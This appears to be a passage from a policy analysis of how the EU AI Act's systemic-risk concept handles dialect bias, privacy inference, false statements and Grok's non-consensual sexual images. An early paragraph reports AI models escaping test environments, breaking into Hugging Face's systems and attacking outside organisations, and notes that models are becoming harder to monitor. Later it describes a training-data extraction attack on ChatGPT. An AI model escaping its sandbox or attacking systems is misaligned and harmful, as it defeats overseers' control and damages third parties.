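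The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president, told Euractiv that the requests covered, among other subjects, how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor models after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports.

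Virkkunen did not name discrimination or privacy as a subject. Two of the subjects Virkkunen did name could still help with rights, since bias researchers need access to models and some discrimination appears only after release. The questions on Article 55 may also have covered how companies identify systemic risks, which would be the natural place to ask about rights.

Two incidents from the summer then took up much of the Commission's attention. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

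In October, the Commission sent both companies further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The case is legally uncertain because the models escaped during tests and the Act exempts research. But both companies have signed the code, and in its recitals signatories recognise that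 they should assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout development, including before release.

The first investigations would thus concern cyber offence and loss of control, two of the specified risks. This priority is reasonable after real attacks on outside organisations. It also follows from how the code works, since a company cannot claim that it never identified these risks. An investigation into discrimination would have to begin with the harder question of whether the company should have identified the risk.

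The European Commission has said that, for signatories, it will focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to the code. If the AI Office checked only that a company had completed each step, a badly reasoned decision to drop discrimination as a risk could pass. But the code requires good faith, and the Commission remains responsible for enforcing Article 55. It could ask each signatory for its record of how it decided whether to drop the risk, and compare the answers. If one company had tested for dialect bias and found a serious problem, while another had dismissed the risk after reading three studies, the second would need to justify its decision.

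Complaints could give the Office a reason to ask. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the Office has opened a complaint tool to any person or organisation, and separate channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on models. The rejected tenants could use the complaint tool, but they would first have to discover that a model was involved. The software company is better placed, because it can compare the model's scores for different letters and use its own channel to complain that the developer has breached its Article 55 duties.

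The AI Office's work on rights elsewhere in the Act includes a template, drafted with the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, for the impact assessments that certain users of high-risk systems must carry out from 2 December 2027. The Commission is accepting comments on the template until 15 January 2027. The template is for organisations that use AI systems, so it does not require model developers to look for bias.

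In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French organisation CeSIA pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims. They were mainly concerned about cyberattacks and loss of control, but the problem is greater for discrimination, where a provider can end the assessment with its own statement before any testing.

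Rights groups have also gained a more formal role. On 16 November 2026, the Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together commercial and non-commercial interests, elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe as one of two co-chairs. She had co-written the protest against the third draft for making rights risks optional. The forum can now put that argument to the Commission directly, but it cannot change the code or open an investigation.

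## Discrimination, privacy and sexual images without consent as test cases

A provider that wants to drop a rights risk from its list will usually argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. On the best-supported reading of that requirement, a risk qualifies only if it is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in weaker ones. Researchers have measured this for several kinds of discrimination and loss of privacy, and the results differ considerably between kinds. Sexual images made without consent are the hardest case for the definition, because small models that anyone can download also produce them.

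### The same message in two dialects

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models judge people by how they write. CDT Europe relied on this study when it objected to the third draft of the code.

The researchers took tweets in African American English and translations of them into standard American English. They put each text into a sentence such as "A person who says this tends to be", and measured the probability the model assigned to words like "lazy" or "intelligent" as the next word. The prompts never mentioned race. The main set contained 2,019 pairs with the same meaning, so any difference had to come from the dialect. A second set, in which the meanings did not match, gave similar results.

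They tested twelve versions of five models, the most advanced of which was GPT-4. When they asked openly about African Americans, GPT-4's strongest associations included "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious". For people who wrote in the dialect, they included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". Overall, the hidden stereotypes were more negative than any that researchers had recorded among Americans since such studies began in 1933.

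The dialect also affected the models' decisions. They matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, and standard English speakers with jobs such as professor or economist. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of dialect speakers and 62.1% of standard English speakers. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of dialect speakers and 22.8% of standard English speakers. Hofmann and colleagues accept that the tasks are artificial. Dialect alone can change a model's decision, but the experiments didn't measure how many people a real product would harm.

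The relevant results for the specificity requirement are those on model size. Larger models understood the dialect better and showed less open prejudice against African Americans, but more hidden prejudice against people who used the dialect. A plausible reason, which the experiment did not test, is that a model can only apply a stereotype about a dialect if it recognises the dialect, and larger models are better at that.

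This evidence has limits. The cleanest comparisons are between versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 that differ only in size, and the largest of these has about three billion parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. The researchers' direct comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 also doesn't support their claim that training with human feedback is associated with stronger hidden prejudice. After such training, open stereotypes became much more favourable, but hidden ones did not change significantly.

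### Dialect prejudice in research from 2026

More recent work confirms that the prejudice has persisted. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, used the same approach to study judgments about housing, which makes their results directly relevant to the letting example. They compared standard American English with African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, and found that bias varied with both the racial identity associated with a variety and its prestige. The Nigerian varieties are probably more relevant to tenants in Europe than African American English is, since several EU countries have sizeable Nigerian communities.

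*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that the bias was larger when a model compared texts in the two dialects directly than when it judged each text separately. A tool that ranks letters from tenants makes this kind of comparison, so a developer that tested its model on one letter at a time would underestimate the bias.

The same researchers also found that the bias increased further when they told a model which dialect a text was in. This complicates the view that models show prejudice only covertly. It doesn't contradict the earlier study outright, because naming a dialect is different from naming a race. But it suggests that developers have dealt with open prejudice less thoroughly than the models' flattering answers about African Americans implied.

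They also reduced the bias by training a model to give the dialect versions of texts the same scores it had given the standard English versions when shown on their own. This weakens industry's argument that the code should cover only risks a provider can mitigate in the model itself, because dialect prejudice appears to be such a risk.

However, the level reading requires the risk to be higher in more advanced models, so persistence is not enough. Hacker and colleagues review the research on this and find no simple pattern. Anthropic's work on training with feedback suggests that larger models can lose certain explicit biases. A large comparison from 2024 found that bias depends heavily on the model and the context, and that size doesn't guarantee fairness. Other research found that implicit bias increased with size in the Llama and GPT families. The evidence for growth comes mostly from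 older models, and these comparisons would need repeating on models released in 2026.

### How the choice of test decides the answer

Under the code, the developer in the letting example can choose how to test its new model for bias, and these results suggest that its choice could change what it finds. Direct questions about ethnic groups will probably reveal less prejudice than in older models, and the developer can then conclude that discrimination is not specific to high-impact capabilities. But testing the model with pairs of letters that differ only in dialect may reveal more prejudice than in older models. A developer that prefers a short list of risks therefore has an obvious reason to choose the direct questions.

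The second test is also more relevant, because many companies could ask a model to rank letters, while few landlords will ask for its opinion of an ethnic group. The developer should therefore assess open and hidden prejudice as separate risks rather than average the results. It might reasonably conclude that openly expressed prejudice is no worse in its model than in weaker ones, and still have to identify hidden dialect prejudice as a systemic risk.

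Abdullah and Orji point out that audits limited to a model's text output tend to miss hidden bias, which shows up in the probabilities behind the text. Outsiders often cannot get these probabilities. OpenAI's restrictions, for example, often prevented Hofmann and colleagues from calculating all the ones they wanted for GPT-4. The developer can calculate them, while a landlord or a small software company usually cannot, which is a practical reason to place the duty on the developer.

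The definition's conditions on the value chain and the market are easier to meet for large-scale discrimination. Whether dialect prejudice is a systemic risk therefore depends almost entirely on a measurement that each provider can make.

### What a model remembers and what it can work out

A model can harm privacy by reproducing personal data from its training text. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini and colleagues gave models of different sizes the beginnings of passages from the training data and checked whether the models continued them word for word. In one family of models, a tenfold increase in size raised the share of tested passages reproduced verbatim by about 19 percentage points. Passages that occurred many times in the training data were also much easier to extract.

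Nasr and colleagues showed in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) that this can happen in a commercial product. They asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After a while it began to produce other text instead. Some of this text was copied from the training data and included real people's contact details. For about $200 in fees, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data. ChatGPT's training had made such copying rare in normal conversations but had not removed the data from the model. Similarly, feedback training made GPT-3.5 sound less prejudiced but did not remove the hidden stereotypes.

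A model can also infer personal facts that nobody wrote down. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for details such as each user's location, age and income. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one of the paper's examples, a comment mentions waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work. A model can guess from this where the writer lives, because the traffic manoeuvre is associated with Melbourne. Larger models generally did better, and the models worked far faster and more cheaply than people.

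These experiments are old for this field, and developers have since fixed some of the weaknesses they exploited. But current models know more, reason better and can often search the web, so at least the figures for inference probably understate what is possible now.

Inference fits the specificity requirement better than any other rights risk considered here, because it depends on broad knowledge and the ability to combine small clues, both of which improve as models advance. It resembles the weapons risk in this respect. A stalker could already read through someone's old comments, and a terrorist could already read textbooks, but the model supplies skill and saves time. Inference also meets the value chain condition in the same way as the weapons risk, since every product that gives access to the model may let users make such inferences.

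Memorisation is a less certain case. Larger models memorise more, and size is closely related to the computation that Article 51 uses to presume high-impact capabilities. But copying a telephone number is not an advanced capability in the ordinary sense. A smaller model trained on the same number hundreds of times might reproduce it more readily than a larger one trained on it once, and a developer can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from its data. A provider could reasonably argue that its methods matter more than how advanced its model is, but it would have to measure extraction to show this.

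The market condition is harder for both to meet. A chatbot that helps someone find a former partner's new address will hardly affect the economy. The case for counting loss of privacy as a systemic risk therefore depends more on the constitutional interpretation than the case for discrimination does. Under that interpretation, serious damage to fundamental rights is itself an impact on the Union market.

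Data protection law covers the two harms unevenly. The European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024 deals with personal data that someone can extract from a model. A model could pass the Opinion's anonymity test and still infer where a Reddit user lives from comments pasted into the prompt. Whoever pastes them in may be breaking the GDPR, but this is unlikely to deter a stalker. The model's developer is better placed to prevent such inferences.

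The chairs kept discrimination on the code's compulsory list for two drafts but never put privacy there. This seems rather odd, because inferring personal facts is more plausibly specific to advanced models than most discrimination is.

### False statements about people

Models also generate false claims about people. Hacker and colleagues mention a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely connected to the murder of children. They consider such a case serious for the person concerned but not systemic if it remains rare.

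The evidence here, by contrast, suggests that more capable models produce less false information. In one study that Hacker and colleagues cite, the rate of false information was 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4, and other research also finds that larger and newer models make fewer errors. On the level reading, it is hard to call a harm specific to the most advanced models if it becomes rarer as models improve. Hacker and colleagues respond that an advanced model may present a falsehood more convincingly, with sources that look correct, so people may be more likely to act on it. They admit that this argument depends on the situation and is narrow at best.

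They are right to be cautious. If an advanced model makes 29 errors where an older one made 40, each error would have to do about 1.4 times as much harm for the total to stay the same, and a good deal more for the risk to be significantly higher. That is possible if people check the advanced model's answers less, but it would need evidence. The code lists hallucination, like discriminatory bias, among the sources of risk that providers must consider, but being listed doesn't make either one a systemic risk.

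### Grok and the undressing of people on X

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could post a photograph of a real person and, with a few words, get Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit it so that the person appeared undressed. The victims included children and Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister.

Estimates of the number of images vary. DW reported about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including tens of thousands that appeared to depict children. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites a figure from the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Both totals work out at 200,000 or more a day, though they cover different periods and groups of people. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle,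 2026) reports that at least 23,000 of the images were child sexual abuse material.

X first restricted the tool to paying subscribers, who could still use it for abuse, and then announced technical restrictions under pressure from European regulators. A Commission official said that these measures had not convinced the Commission, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X*. In June 2026, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that a Wired investigation had found dozens of sexual deepfakes still available on Grok's own website, along with public guides to getting around the restrictions.

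The Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act on 26 January 2026. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, explains that the Commission relied on the duties in Articles 34 and 35 to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) names three of these risks: the spread of illegal content, negative effects relating to gender-based violence, and serious harm to physical and mental well-being. The Commission is also examining whether X should have sent it a separate risk assessment before adding Grok's functions to the platform.

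The Commission could do little under the AI Act at that point, because its powers to enforce the Act's duties on model providers did not begin until August 2026 and the Act did not yet ban such images. The Digital Services Act was also easier to apply, because the Commission did not have to show that Grok was more advanced than other chatbots or that the images affected a market.

IT-Online reports that the Commission had already sent X questions about Grok on 19 September 2025, partly because of antisemitic posts. X was also fined €120 million in December 2025, but for other breaches, such as deceptive design and poor data access for researchers. When Vergnolle wrote on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after the Commission opened the Grok case, it had still not reached a decision.

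### A risk assessment that left out the chatbot

Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes that Article 34 covers all three variants of Grok because each is either part of X's service or a related system, although X might argue that Grok belongs to a different company.

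The omission also matters for the AI Act because Recital 118 presumes that a platform's risk management under the Digital Services Act generally covers a model inside it. For Grok, that presumption would rest on an assessment that X never made. Hacker and colleagues call Grok a nearly perfect example of a model and a platform creating a risk together. The chatbot made the images, while X supplied the photographs, an audience and a way to send the result to the victim.

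The combination also makes it hard to say what was specific to Grok's capabilities. Some of the harm did depend on them, because Grok followed a plain instruction, whereas older tools often required a user to mark the clothes in a picture or find a special website. But Grok surely produced 200,000 images a day mainly because it was built into a social network where millions of people already posted their pictures. The same is true of the model that becomes popular because it comes with the office software. On the level reading, this kind of reach does not make a risk specific to high-impact capabilities.

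The value chain condition also fits poorly. The images spread from user to user, the kind of horizontal spread that the Digital Services Act addresses. If X is considered a product built on xAI's model, the harm did pass along a value chain, but a very short one.

### Why small models are enough

A model does not need to be advanced to make a fake nude image of a real person. An image generator learns from its training pictures what bodies look like. Given a photograph of a clothed person, it replaces the clothes with a plausible body that matches the person's pose and skin. This requires no reasoning and no information about the person beyond the photograph, and the result is fictional even when it looks real.

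Developers have released many capable image models with open weights, so anyone can download the numbers that make up the model. A user can then remove the safety filter, train the model further on sexual pictures and run it on a good home computer. The developer cannot recall the copies. Hacker and colleagues cite sexual abuse with such models as a documented case of severe harm from non-frontier models, and as a reason to stop tying systemic risk to the most advanced ones.

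In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites that host or advertise such images for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They connected 50 members with sexual deepfakes, 46 of them women, or about one in six of the women in Parliament. Most of the harm was on small sites, often outside the EU, to which the strictest duties of the Digital Services Act do not apply.

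The figure of one in six needs some care because it covers more than live images. The researchers found live manipulated images of eight members, all women, on the sites. For 22 members, they found pages that put a link to an undressing tool next to the politician's biography or portrait. Many of the other results were search engine entries for pages that had disappeared or may never have contained an image. Still, a page that invites strangers to digitally undress a named politician is harmful even if nobody has done so yet.

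Sexual images made without consent are therefore the weakest of the three cases under the AI Act's definition, although few people would call them the least serious. Small models already produce convincing images, so the most advanced models add little to the risk of any single image. A provider of an advanced model must still consider them because the code gives them as an example, but it could plausibly conclude that they are not a systemic risk of its model.

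### What the 2026 ban covers

The EU legislators dealt with the problem through a separate ban on undressing tools. The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus did not contain one. A coalition led by the children's rights group 5Rights called for a ban in a letter in February 2026, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *5Rights’ Coalition help secure EU ban on nudifying AI but gaps remain*. The Council and Parliament both added one to their negotiating positions in March, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

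The European Union added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act. One covers realistic images, video, audio or similar material that depicts an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material, whether or not it shows a real child.

A company may not market an AI system that makes such material in either of two situations:

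- making it is the system's intended purpose;
- the system can foreseeably and repeatedly make it without significant technical changes, and the company has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this and to correct misuse.

Grok in January 2026 fits the second situation quite well. xAI had not built the chatbot to undress people, but anyone could make it do so with a short instruction, and the safeguards failed. According to recital 12, suitable measures include removing certain pictures from the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. A company's measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably work, but they do not have to make misuse impossible.

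The ban does not cover everything people objected to on X. The legislators limited the first prohibition to intimate parts and explicit activity, so a picture that puts a stranger in a bikini usually falls outside it, although it may well count as sexualised in the totals above. Cartoonish pictures also fall outside it. For child sexual abuse material, the ban exempts activities that national law permits, such as police work and testing whether a system complies with the ban.

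Users are liable only if they use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. Even then, the AI Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The case of a teenager who uses AI to turn a classmate's photo into a nude image therefore falls mainly under criminal law.

The ban is weaker for open-weight models than it looks, because it applies to AI systems, and a downloadable model without a user interface may not be one. Someone who trains such a model further and offers it on a website becomes responsible, but may be anonymous and live outside the EU. The legislators also accepted in recital 12 that what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how a developer has released its system, including as open source. Shultz and colleagues wanted the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models and the pages that direct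 visitors to undressing tools.

National authorities and the AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum percentage for breaches of the duties on models. On the first day of the ban, the European Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent the spread of undressing apps, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. It used the Digital Services Act, which makes sense because a few large companies control how most people find such apps. Draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

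A day later, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a law, but their continued availability is consistent with the audit's finding that regulators cannot easily reach much of this industry. Vergnolle doubts whether new provisions are the best answer when the Commission has not yet finished enforcing the old ones against X.

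The ban contains none of the conditions in Article 3(65). It applies to a system of any size, and the prohibition on intimate images protects a single identifiable person, without requiring an impact on the market or spread along the value chain. Parliament and the Council could have added sexual images to the definition of systemic risk, or told the Commission to do more with that definition. They chose instead to prohibit a harm that they considered urgent and that did not depend on advanced models.

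### How Hacker and colleagues judge the two laws

Hacker and colleagues conclude that the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. They test both laws on discrimination, false information and environmental harm, and call false information a prime example of where the laws may diverge. Discrimination is a straightforward case under the Digital Services Act because Article 34 expressly mentions non-discrimination under Article 21 of the Charter. A very large platform therefore has to assess it, whatever technology causes it. Hacker and colleagues also treat the spread of large numbers of sexual images of women as a form of discrimination. This is consistent with an audit in which 46 of the 50 affected politicians were women.

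They also conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk under the AI Act, but only after addressing the mixed evidence on model size and showing an effect on the market. They would rather judge a harm by how many people it affects, whether it damages groups as well as individuals, whether it can be reversed, and whether it spreads through connected systems. By these criteria, one biased answer is not a systemic risk, but a bias is if it shapes millions of decisions about jobs and housing, which a later update of the model does not undo.

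The table compares their conclusions with the evidence. The Digital Services Act column applies only where a model is part of a very large platform or search engine.

| Harm | Digital Services Act | AI Act, according to Hacker and colleagues | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | Covered | Systemic | Good for hidden dialect prejudice, poor for open prejudice |
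| False statements about people | Covered | Doubtful | Good, because error rates fall as models improve |
| Sexual images without consent | Covered | Severe harm that the focus on advanced models misses | Good, because small models can produce them |
| Inference of personal facts | Covered as a risk to privacy | Not one of their cases | The AI Act's definition works fairly well here |

The Grok case supports their view that the Digital Services Act has the better concept of systemic risk. The Commission could open proceedings within weeks, without a debate about the frontier of capabilities. But X, which had a duty to assess such risks, still left its chatbot out of three reports in a row. The law also does not reach the small websites that hosted most of the deepfakes of politicians.

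The case also weakens one of their arguments about the AI Act. They connect discrimination to the most advanced models partly because people use those models more widely and trust them more. But Grok's images spread mainly because of the platform it belonged to, so wide use is not reliable evidence of advanced capability. The research on dialect gives them a stronger argument, because the prejudice itself increased with model size, at least in models from a few years ago.

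## Arguments for and against one concept for rights and safety

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk fits the inference of personal facts fairly well but fits sexual images made without consent badly. The legislators may only have drafted the definition clumsily, in which case they could repair it, or they may have been wrong to put discrimination and biological weapons under one heading. Anyone who defends a single concept has to justify both using the same test to decide which harms count and having the same companies and regulator deal with both kinds of harm, though the second is much easier to justify.

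### Why one duty might serve both

The case for a single concept has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The same model can discriminate against tenants and help criminals attack hospitals.
2. To discover either problem, someone needs access to the model, time to test it and reports of what has gone wrong.
3. To correct either problem, a regulator must be able to make the developer change or withdraw the model.
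4. Building these arrangements twice is wasteful, and people who look at only one kind of harm may not notice that their safeguards cause the other.
5. The law should therefore put both kinds of harm under one duty.

Much of the evidence comes from two studies led by Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute. Both date from November 2024, the month of the code's first draft.

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviews the academic literature on large-scale risks from AI. The team found 1,781 documents in three databases and removed the duplicates. Three researchers then independently screened the remaining 1,452 by title and abstract, and the final review included 86. The team used these to define 13 categories of systemic risk, including discrimination, fundamental rights, loss of control, security and warfare. The paper lists the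 categories alphabetically, not by severity or likelihood.

This doesn't show that all 13 categories meet the Act's definition. The researchers quoted Article 3(65) but took it to mean large-scale risks to society, and they searched for phrases such as "societal harm" and "existential risk". They did not apply the specificity requirement or judge whether any of the risks was plausible.

Their list of 50 sources of risk is more useful for the argument, because several contribute to both kinds of harm. These include models whose workings nobody fully understands, people's tendency to trust AI too readily, and the dominance of a few models. A better method for examining a model's workings could help a developer find both hidden prejudice and hidden aims.

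The second study tested more directly whether the same measures work for both rights and safety. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 experts to complete a survey, and 76 did. The experts rated how effectively 27 measures would reduce each of four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons and other serious dangers to public health, and harmful bias and discrimination. The table lists the eight measures that the researchers recommended. For each measure, it gives the lowest and highest share of experts, across the four risks, who agreed that it would work.

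| Measure | Lowest | Highest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70% | 91% | 21 points |
| Risk assessment before release | 70% | 86% | 16 points |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66% | 75% | 9 points |
| Outside assessment of how a developer tests | 63% | 83% | 20 points |
| Independent audits before release | 62% | 87% | 25 points |
| Risk committees, ethics boards and internal audit | 59% | 79% | 20 points |
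| Limits set by a third party that halt development or release | 51% | 78% | 27 points |
| Filters on a model's input and output | 51% | 84% | 33 points |

A majority backed all eight measures for every risk, including discrimination. Agreement varied least across risks for whistleblower protection, which works the same way whatever the whistleblower reports, and most for filters. A filter can detect a request for malware, but it cannot detect from one low score whether an applicant's dialect caused it. This suggests that institutions are easier to share across risks than technical safeguards.

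The survey measured opinions about the measures rather than their results. The researchers asked participants to assume that each measure was legally required, well executed and competently supervised, which is a strong assumption. Everyone rated all four risks, although only 18% specialised in discrimination and bias, compared with 38% in AI safety. In their comments, some experts doubted that audits would detect bias or slowly developing harms. Some also thought that emergency drills, another of the 27 measures, suited sudden dangers better than gradual ones.

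An opponent can accept all of this and still reject a single concept, because the AI Office could supervise separate duties on discrimination and on dangerous capabilities. A tax office likewise uses the same inspectors for income tax and value added tax, though each tax has its own rules.

The best reply is that safeguards against one harm can cause the other. One safeguard covered in the survey is checking users' identities before giving them access to a powerful model. Such checks may keep out a terrorist, but they also leave the developer holding identity data about everyone else. A developer that assesses only the weapons risk will see the benefit of the checks and overlook the loss of privacy. This is a good reason to assess both harms together, but it does not show that both should have to pass the same test to count as systemic risks, which is what Article 3(65) requires.

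### Can a provider weigh a right like a risk?

Many lawyers would object to the step at which a provider turns a right into a probability and a severity. Their argument goes like this:

1. A right protects each person who holds it, so a benefit to others does not by itself justify violating it.
2. Article 52(1) of the Charter allows a restriction of a right only if, among other things, it is necessary and proportionate.
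3. A risk assessment combines how likely and how serious a harm is, and accepts whatever remains below a limit.
4. A provider can therefore carry out a risk assessment correctly and still accept an interference that a court would not.

Suppose a developer finds that its model scores letters in one dialect two percentage points lower than equivalent letters in another. Its own limit is three points, so it considers the risk acceptable. A court deciding whether the difference was necessary would ask whether the developer could have removed it. If another week of training would have been enough, the developer would struggle to justify even a small difference.

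Palumbo adds a constitutional objection to companies doing this weighing. In both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the legislators named broad public interests and left companies to define the risks to those interests and balance the interests against one another, under the Commission's supervision. Palumbo calls this power "quasi-regulatory" because in the EU such choices normally belong to the legislature and the executive.

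The clearest cases of companies balancing fundamental rights come from platforms, which restrict some lawful posts to reduce the risk of disinformation. A model developer could do something similar by training its model to refuse all requests for persuasive political messages. That might reduce the risk of manipulation, but it would also limit users' lawful expression. The developer would be deciding how to balance free expression and fair elections, possibly with its own commercial interests in mind.

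Palumbo asks whether EU law permits this. In *Meroni*, a judgment from the 1950s, the Court of Justice limited the powers that EU institutions may delegate to private bodies, and later cases developed the principle that political choices belong to the legislature. Palumbo also raises a rule-of-law concern, that if a company and the Commission shape a decision together, the people affected may not know whom to hold accountable or whom to sue. Palumbo leaves these questions for further research and does not conclude that the Act is unlawful.

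One good objection to the rights argument is that courts also weigh things when they decide whether a restriction is proportionate. They consider how serious the interference is and often how likely the danger is that the restriction is meant to prevent. Raphaël Gellert, whom Palumbo cites, titled an article on the GDPR *We Have Always Managed Risks in Data Protection Law*.

The other objection, drawn from Palumbo's own analysis, is that fundamental rights are established legal concepts, whereas "public security" and "society as a whole" are vaguer and more politically contested. A provider assessing discrimination can consult decades of equality law, but it has no comparable source for assessing harm to society as a whole. Difficulty of definition is therefore a weaker reason to exclude rights than to exclude these other interests.

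A defender of the rights argument can reply that a court gives its reasons in public after hearing the person affected, while a provider decides alone and mostly in confidence. That is true, but it is more an objection to the procedure than to the concept. The AI Office could ask each provider whether it could have reduced an interference further at reasonable cost. Companies that rely on a legitimate interest already face a similar question under the GDPR.

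### Harm to small groups

Thresholds based on scale are harder to fix. Suppose one model wrongly rejects 1% of a million applicants for flats, or 10,000 people, spread evenly over the population. A second model wrongly rejects 900 people, all from a linguistic minority with 2,000 applicants. Measured by the number of victims, the second model does 9% of the harm. Yet it rejects 45% of the minority's applicants, and members of that minority will probably face the same bias at the next agency.

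Which model presents the greater systemic risk depends on what "systemic" means for a right. Palumbo distinguishes two meanings. The word can describe the source of the harm, so that a risk is systemic when a large technical system interferes with many individual rights. It can also describe damage to the social systems that people need to enjoy their rights. Counting victims fits the first meaning and makes the second model look less risky. If systemic risk means damage to social systems, the second model looks worse, because the housing market has largely stopped working for one community.

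Palumbo analyses both meanings but leaves open which should guide risk management, and considers the choice political and ethical as well as legal. The Act's text doesn't settle it. A bias against a very small group can meet the value chain condition by spreading to hundreds of products, but a provider could still deny that harm to 900 people has a "significant impact on the Union market".

Hacker and colleagues partly solve this in their own framework, where discrimination is large enough when it affects "substantial portions of protected groups across the Union". This measures harm as a share of the group, which is much fairer to small minorities than a total. But the words "across the Union" would still exclude a community that lives in only one country.

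### The limits of evaluators' time

People who worry most about catastrophes have a different reason to keep the list of risks short:

1. Developers and the AI Office have a limited number of experts.
2. Every additional risk needs its own tests, specialists and paperwork.
3. Weapons, cyber offence and loss of control could kill very many people or cause damage that nobody can reverse.
4. A developer can tie a test of dangerous capabilities to a limit at which it stops a release, but nobody has agreed how much bias is too much.
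5. Providers should therefore concentrate on catastrophic risks and leave most harm to rights to other laws.

The best-known scientific assessment of AI risk has recently narrowed its scope in a similar way. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cover only "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They sort these into three groups:

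- malicious use, which includes criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons;
- malfunctions, which include unreliable output and loss of control;
- systemic risks, by which they mean effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

The 2025 edition also covered bias and privacy, but the new one leaves them out. This matters for the debate about the code because the rights groups' joint letter had cited the 2025 edition as evidence of an international consensus, and the groups could hardly cite the new one that way. Bengio and colleagues also note in a footnote that the AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently.

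The reasons for narrowing the report support only part of the safety argument. The report narrowed its scope to focus on questions where scientific understanding is weakest, and to complement other assessments that cover human rights, fairness and privacy. It did not argue that bias is less serious or that companies should test for it less. It still covers sexual images made without consent, as a form of malicious use.

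One of those other assessments comes from a United Nations scientific panel, which published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the report covers seven domains, with security in one and human rights, information and democracy in another. Yoshua Bengio, who also leads a narrower assessment, co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa.

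Scientists can divide the work this way because a second panel studies what the first leaves out. But nobody has a clear duty to test what a model provider leaves out, and the safety argument would be much stronger if another law imposed that duty.

The premise about limited expertise is also only partly right. A linguist who studies dialects could not design a test of whether a model helps with pathogens, so hiring one does not leave a company with fewer virologists. But companies can move money and senior managers' attention from one risk to another. The shortage at the AI Office is real, since a team of 36 people cannot examine every signatory's work on all 13 categories in Uuk and colleagues' taxonomy with equal care.

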